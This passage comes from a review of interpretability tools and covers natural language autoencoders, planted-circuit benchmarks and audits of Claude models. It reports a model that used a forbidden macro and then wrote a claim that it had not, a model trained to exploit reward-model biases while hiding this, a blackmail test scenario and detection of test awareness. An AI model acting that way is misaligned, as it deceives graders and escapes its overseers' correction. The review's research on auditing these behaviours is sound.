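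They take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation, in which steering with this vector could work much like adding a sentence to the instructions saying that even numbers are penalized. On that interpretation, the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice of number, but leaves open whether the activation holds a belief, a record of the instructions or only a tendency towards certain outputs.

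### False details

The description of the couplet also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. To study such confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. This method could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

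Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records cited a relevant chronicle that the passage did not mention.

The researchers also described the activations at each of the last ten tokens of each text, and found that a claim in the final description was more likely to be true if it also appeared at earlier tokens. This repetition is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because activations at neighbouring tokens have much in common and the same mistake can recur.

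Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, 76–93% of the NLAs' claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text.

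These percentages may include true statements, because the judge saw only the text up to the token in question and could count a correct statement about what the model was going to write as unsupported. Lek and colleagues used different models and a different judge from the original study, which may explain why one study found a flat rate and the other a rising one. Training did not make the descriptions more reliable in either study.

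The descriptions still contained a lot of information. A judge model given only the description from a released NLA picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues give an example of a description that is both informative and false. The text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the text is revealing a person's real name, and the last two surnames resemble the right one, so they may well have helped the reconstructor.

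### Identifying an activation without describing it

The main objection to NLAs is that a text can identify an activation without being a true account of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description which says that the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might leave the reconstruction just as good. Even when such a claim does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for bringing the reconstruction closer to the activation, not for being true.

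The deletion experiment fits this argument, because removing false claims related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than removing unrelated false claims. The reconstruction seems to depend on how close a claim is to the content of the text, and true claims are usually closest. If it depended on truth instead, all false claims should have been equally useless.

The same objection applies to a similar method that Chalnev developed independently and published in March 2026 as *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. According to Lek and colleagues, his verbaliser has a different warm start, learning to answer questions about activations and to predict the surrounding tokens. But reinforcement learning then rewards it, too, for descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt.

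*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests the objection on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It uses the reconstructor to convert two competing descriptions into vectors, and picks the description whose vector is closer to the real activation. This test should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader can't interpret.

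| Competing description | How often the original won |
|---|---|
| A description of another conversation's activation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same description with one claim changed to a false one | 60.2% |
| The same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% |

In one conversation, the changed claim was that the user was asking about copyright instead of trademarks. On average, changing a claim moved the estimate 0.06 degrees further from the true activation. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true moved it 1.78 degrees further, and using another conversation's description moved it 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore far more sensitive to wording than to whether a claim was true.

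The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so it could be due to chance. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, but Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims in the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted. If many of the original claims were false, some of the edits replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason to expect the original to do better. The result is good evidence that changing one claim has little effect on the reconstructor's output, but weaker evidence about how the reconstructor treats true claims in particular.

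There is also evidence that descriptions systematically reflect what is in a vector. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four released NLAs on word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". For this example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and had the verbaliser describe the result. Across all the analogies, 80–87% of the descriptions named the target word ("queen" in this example), and almost none named the subtracted word.

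A verbaliser might produce "queen" only because it associates "woman" with "queen". Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore looked at the analogies in which the activation for the third word alone never led to the target. In these cases, the combined vector still led to the target in 77–82% of the descriptions. Text does not normally produce such combined vectors, so these results are hard to explain if the verbaliser only matches familiar activations to what usually accompanies them. The results support claims about which concepts a vector contains, but they do not test what the model uses those concepts for.

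### Caveats and proposed remedies

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but also says that false claims about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch than false claims about the prompt. In the research paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given claim. The verbaliser may also be unable to express some information. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it.

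The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. They prefer NLAs to oracles for generating hypotheses because NLAs aren't asked a question, so their descriptions are less likely to be guesses at what the questioner expects. When the researchers trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

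Lek and colleagues suggest changing what training rewards. For vectors of length 1, the squared error of an estimate u is

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(h · u)

If several activations fit the same description, the average error depends only on their mean. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left average to zero, so the expected error is 2 with or without it. Training therefore does not reward the verbaliser for this description, even though it is true and useful.

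In an alternative method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the description "horizontal" is enough to identify the original direction as right, so the verbaliser is rewarded for it. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Target model | NLA released by Anthropic | Lek and colleagues' rerun | Flow-NLA |
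|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as informative as those from the rerun and had fewer writing defects, but most of their claims still lacked support. Like the old objective, the new one rewards text that helps recover the activation, whether or not the text is true.

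Denamganaï proposes training the verbaliser and the reconstructor to distinguish true descriptions from closely matched false ones, and evaluating NLAs by the same test. This would address the problem more directly, but someone would have to know which descriptions are true. That is possible for claims about the text, but not for claims about what a model intends.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recommends reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and treating the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. It also recommends publishing the error rate on claims that can be checked, as a minimum estimate for those that can't. The test could use the method from the rhyme experiment. A researcher edits one clause and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score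 doesn't support the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies.

Such checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour like choosing a rhyme, where the prediction is clear and the output shows whether it was right. It is much harder to say what behaviour would disprove a description of a hidden goal, or of a suspicion the model never mentions. In Anthropic's audits, the descriptions mentioned testing less often when researchers made the tests look more realistic. This shows that something in the activations tracks how realistic a test looks, but it could be a representation of artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

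## Tests with a known answer, and proofs about what can be identified

Researchers can't check a description of what a language model believes about being tested, because they have no known answer to compare it with. Circuits have the same problem. Conmy and colleagues judged their search algorithm partly by how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand, but those circuits came from similar experiments and could also be wrong. To measure how often a tool is right, researchers usually have to build a network whose workings they know, or at least control its training data, as Nicolson and colleagues did with synthetic images and Olah did with a layer that takes absolute values.

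### Building a network around an answer

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might report what share of the letters so far are "x". One neuron block marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. On "xaxb" the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. Researchers can easily score a proposed circuit because they know which component carries out each step. But compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, since each variable gets its own part of the residual stream.

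InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) trains a network to contain a known circuit. During training, the researchers swap activations between inputs and reward the network for answering as the program would after the same swap. They also penalise any effect from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights look more like an ordinary model's, although the researchers still chose the mechanism.

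For neuron descriptions, Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND in 2023, a collection of functions that stand in for parts of a network. An automated agent can run a function on any input, but it sees only the output and must describe the function from that. Agents built on language models formed and tested hypotheses, and often described a function's overall behaviour correctly. But they tended to miss local exceptions, such as a small range of inputs where a different rule applies, and they failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. Such an agent might miss an exception like the Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode.

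### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Planted circuits are still rare, so most comparisons between methods use ordinary models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that uses mostly ordinary models and one with a planted circuit. Everyone gets the same prompts and replacement inputs, and the final test set is hidden.

In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by their importance for a task, such as the names task, arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. For the ordinary models, which range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, the main score is CMD, where 0 means that the circuits match the model. For the model with a planted circuit, the researchers can check the ranking directly. The score is then the chance that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

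| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Names task in GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over a layer's activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

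EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best overall across the tasks and ordinary models, and the other three methods at the top of the table were competitive. The remaining methods ranked differently in the two columns. Patching each edge, which measures effects instead of estimating them, gave the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 small but ranked the planted edges worse than chance. Information flow routes, which keep an edge when the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, did as well as EAP-IG on the planted circuit but badly on faithfulness.

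Mueller and colleagues suggest that patching did worse because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately. The test also has only one planted circuit, and even random rankings scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little. Still, the method with the best faithfulness score may not be the one that finds the true circuit most often.

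In the other track, the researcher picks a variable that the model might compute, and a method has to find where the model stores it. For 17 + 25, the variable could be whether to carry a 1. The test replaces the value at that location with the value from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the method found the right location, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions so that such swaps succeed, did best. One test was to find where Gemma 2 2B represents the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Swaps along DAS directions gave the expected answer 77% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons, 51% for selected sparse-autoencoder features and 44% for the whole activation vector. Autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons in this track,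 which agrees with their poor results in AxBench. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the hypothesis under test.

No method found the carry reliably. The results for Gemma were at chance, and the best for Llama was 65%. This track has no known answer, so the failure could mean that the methods missed the carry variable or that the models don't use one. The second is plausible, because the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained no carrying step.

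### When the more faithful circuit is the worse one

Researchers who have several candidate circuits normally keep the one with the highest faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 14 reference circuits to test whether this picks the better circuit. Ten were planted circuits from InterpBench. People had found the other four in language models, where they complete names, later years, code documentation and acronyms.

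They measure a circuit's quality by how often it gives the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts (for the years task, how often it gives a valid later year). Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's on 100 other prompts. Faithfulness misranks two circuits of the same size if, for example, the first agrees with the model on 95% of the new prompts and the second on 90%, but the second has the higher faithfulness.

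Geng and colleagues first tested faithfulness without search algorithms. They made variants of each reference circuit by replacing between one component and 75% of its components with components from outside the circuit, using 30 random seeds for each amount. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of variants for the circuits people had found, and 0.7–16.3% for the planted ones. Replacing them with zeros often gave far worse results, and on the years task it raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. For one planted circuit, using zeros led to the wrong choice in 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and a variant, and the preferred circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

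Next, they ran each of four search algorithms on every task with 30 seeds, which gave 1,680 circuits. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked two circuits from the same algorithm on the four language-model tasks. Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep.

| Algorithm | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
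| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Most of the mistakes in the first column were small. On average, the preferred circuit agreed with the model only 0.9–2.0 points less often than the alternative, and with 100 test prompts, some differences of that size are probably noise. Ablating with zeros led to more serious mistakes. Among variants of the circuits people had found, the preferred circuit was at least five points worse in 65% of the misrankings with zeros, compared with 12% of those with activations from other prompts. But the measure of quality also comes from runs that use activations from other prompts, so zeros do worse partly because different ablations favour different circuits.

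Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the inputs that the remaining components receive, which can differ from anything they would get in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that made the better circuit the more faithful one, on new prompts as well. Restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough in 60 pairs. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success easier, but the result is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the misrankings.

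As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism. The circuits people found aren't a reliable standard either. Their circuit for code documentation gave the model's answer on only 34% of new prompts, and three of the four algorithms found circuits that did slightly better on average than the ones people found.

### Descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

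A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a method meant to find learned features should score poorly on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder.

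The researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. As a check, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to near chance, so the test can detect features that have no pattern.

The descriptions of the random network may well be true. A random layer still treats the same token in a consistent way, and it can preserve sparse structure in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

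Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are unchanged and only the directions differ, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover them. An untrained network could therefore have a feature for the word "return", with an accurate description.

Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores did not show by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

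Other results limit how widely the finding applies. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text already has sparse features that correspond to meaning, because most words are rare, while a useful chess concept may be common.

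Heap and colleagues also narrowed their claim. Their paper was previously titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under that title. The current title attributes the problem to the metrics, and the paper says that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones. A good average score for descriptions therefore can't show that the features came from training, and researchers who want to claim that they did should also report the score for a random network.

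### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a perfect test score wouldn't identify the correct explanation if many explanations achieved it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations for a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

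They first listed every possible circuit and ran each as a network of its own. Eighty-five gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | 1 means "above 0.5" | 1 means "above 1.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
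| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cutoff and AND with the higher one. Choices like this multiply from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had a total of 45,543 readings consistent with their activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Starting from an algorithm didn't lead to a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways to compute XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They required every swap of activations to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted, the same kind of test as in the benchmark's carry example. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 ways to match them to the network.

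As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so they overstate how many different explanations compete. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, for their copying task in Pythia models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by the circuits for most kinds of input recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. It may therefore matter little which of these circuits a search returns. But it does matter whether a neuron computes OR or AND, and nobody has shown that this kind of ambiguity disappears in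 large models.

Méloux and colleagues consider several extra criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different account because it has one more neuron. A stricter rule would require an explanation to cover all the network's states, with a reason for any component left out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Or they could stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only whether the one they have lets them predict and control the network's behaviour well enough for a stated purpose, such as editing the model.

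### Why flexible mappings prove nothing

The swaps in these tests depend on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. DAS allows only linear mappings, which rotate the activation space before the swap. More flexible mappings could capture any information stored in a more complicated way, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

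The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the right answers.

Since every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its activation, compute the value that the algorithm would compute, and output an activation that produces the required result. The mapping then contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network does.

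A mapping that is possible in theory might be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. On the names task, the algorithm's variable recorded the order of the two names. Flexible mappings produced the expected answers almost perfectly in Pythia models with random weights, on examples held out from training. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping fitted it almost perfectly from the start. Linear mappings came close only once the model was fully trained.

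Linear tests are therefore informative because they can fail, and they did fail on random models. But restricting the mappings to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, and the test provides no evidence for this. Researchers debated the same issue with probes and never settled how powerful a probe should be.

This matters for the benchmark because *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition based on it, reports that nonlinear methods were substantially better at finding variables. Mueller and colleagues had also hoped that more complex features would reveal the carry. Such gains may reflect better methods or merely more flexible ones. Running each method on a randomly initialised copy of the model would help to tell which, because a method that also finds the carry there must be supplying it. Sutter and colleagues' result doesn't cast the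 same doubt on the winning approaches in the circuit track, which combined several rankings or filtered out components with unstable contributions.

### Training a network to be readable

Another response is to train the network so that there is less to disentangle. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, mostly about Python code, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models that predict text equally well.

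One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. A person can trace this mechanism through the weights, much as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors, but here few small weights are left unexplained.

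For a given model size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off, but they need 100–1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers had also not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their attempts to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one are preliminary.

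## What the tools have found in working systems

An explanation of a working system is most valuable when it tells people something new that they can check by other means. The check is essential because there is no known correct answer to compare the explanation with.

### Polyps and instruments

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied TCAV to a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. They tested two concepts, polyps and medical instruments, using 20 pairs of example sets for each. The TCAV score for polyps was 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class. Instruments had no significant effect, which seemed reasonable because they appear in both kinds of image.

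The team also used concept relevance propagation, which measures how much each channel in the network contributes to a prediction. The results suggested that the network used instruments and treated the endoscope's tube as a sign of a normal image. A developer relying on TCAV alone would probably have concluded that instruments didn't matter, although an insignificant score doesn't show that a network ignores a concept.

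Five gastroenterologists reviewed the explanations. Three had a positive impression of the TCAV scores and two had a negative one. One of the five didn't want any explanations during a procedure. Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods they tried can help developers, but that none is ready for clinical use. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) finds that researchers have done little with concept-based explanations in medical imaging, possibly because users have to supply the examples.

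### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network that the best players don't already know. Nobody can collect examples of an unknown concept, so they took them from the search AlphaZero runs before each move. They compared the line of play it preferred with a clearly worse one and looked for a nonzero vector v such that

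v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same step of the preferred line and the worse one. Of the vectors that meet this condition, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero.

Most of the vectors were useless for teaching. To find the rest, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate each vector's concept and tested it on new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. They then discarded 27.1% of those remaining because activations on AlphaZero's games reconstructed them no better than activations on grandmasters' games.

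Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the human test. Each tried four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
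| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these counts and this average imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3.

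It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and they acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested this. The researchers did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when they trained it on a concept's positions than on random ones.

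One player solved none of the first four puzzles for a concept and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the player moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened the enemy king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The researchers find it hard to say exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. If the player learned the concept, it was from examples rather than a description.

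In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tested whether AlphaZero uses such vectors. They made vectors for strategic themes that people already knew and added them to AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero then chose the right move more often on puzzles about the theme, and the improvement was largest for the vectors that best identified the theme in new positions. This supports the method, but not any particular new concept.

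### Why Claude replied in Russian

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put activations into words, to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes replied to English messages in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

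Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat weak cues as evidence of the user's native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate, and they later found such examples in the training data.

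This is the audit's clearest success, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about something outside the model. Finding the data shows that the researchers were right about the faulty examples. To show that these examples caused the replies, they would have to train the model without the examples and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

### Signs that the model suspected a test

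Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

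Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by describing the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, in which the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations.

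A response counts as test-aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the rate is sensitive to mistakes. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware. Mistakes seem to be rarer than this in ordinary conversations, where the rate is low, but they could be more common in text that resembles an exam. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed openly, partly because the 50 tokens seldom included the passage where the model mentioned a test.

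The researchers also added a "being tested" vector to the activations or subtracted it, and the rate rose or fell as expected. This shows that the verbaliser responds to the information in the vector. It is weaker evidence of what the model believes, since the researchers had changed the activations the verbaliser reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the model's belief can't be observed, and they recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions. They also note that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, might detect the same thing.

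A similar limit applies to a finding about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, it had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code. According to the descriptions, the line was meant to mislead a grader, which is plausible, but the code alone can't confirm it.

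### An audit with a planted motive

To test NLAs on a case with a known answer, the same researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to behave badly. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score replies during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide what it was doing. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

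According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's own training text contained none of the documents about the invented study, so it was not simply repeating that text. But the NLA started as a copy of the target model, which had been trained on those documents.

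Several details limit how far the result applies to an unknown model. At least 85% of the audits still failed. The researchers chose the NLA's layer using earlier work that located features for these biases, and NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. The new rules may be fairer, but they also favour tools that supply such evidence.

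The NLA was less useful to auditors who could search the right data. Auditors with access only to the first stage of training data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, and adding an NLA didn't help them. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they concentrated on the later stages, and an NLA did help them. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours either group found. It mainly helped auditors connect a behaviour to its cause.

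### What circuits have contributed

In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers used attribution graphs, which trace the influence of learned features on an output, to check an explanation suggested by an NLA. The model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, the researchers gave it a calculation whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

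The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and when the model answered, it attended more to this earlier result than to the tool's output. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model answered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model had registered that the two results disagreed, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph confirms where the answer came from, but it can't show what the model intended.

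Circuit research can also explain safety-relevant behaviour outside an audit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study of 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a preceding statement suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas a model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would have scored zero.

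The researchers traced the errors to attention. Features that detect harm interact with features for refusal, and together they make the model attend less to the correct option. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is strong evidence that the feature affects these answers, though steering might also work through a mechanism other than attention.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

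Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in March 2025. Other researchers had similar results. AxBench, for example, found that autoencoders were poor at steering. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a wider loss of confidence in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model reported different features. Some features were vaguer than their labels, so one labelled "God" might activate on any loosely religious or awe-inspiring text. On practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps usually did no better than simpler methods.

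In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems it considers important for making artificial general intelligence go well, prefers those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and tests its progress empirically.

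In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team uses proxy tasks, which stand in for a future safety problem but can be tested on today's models. Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the examples that had influenced him. A proxy task makes it harder to mistake a convincing explanation for a useful one, because researchers can check whether the method improves the result. But a method can do well on the proxy and still fail on the future problem.

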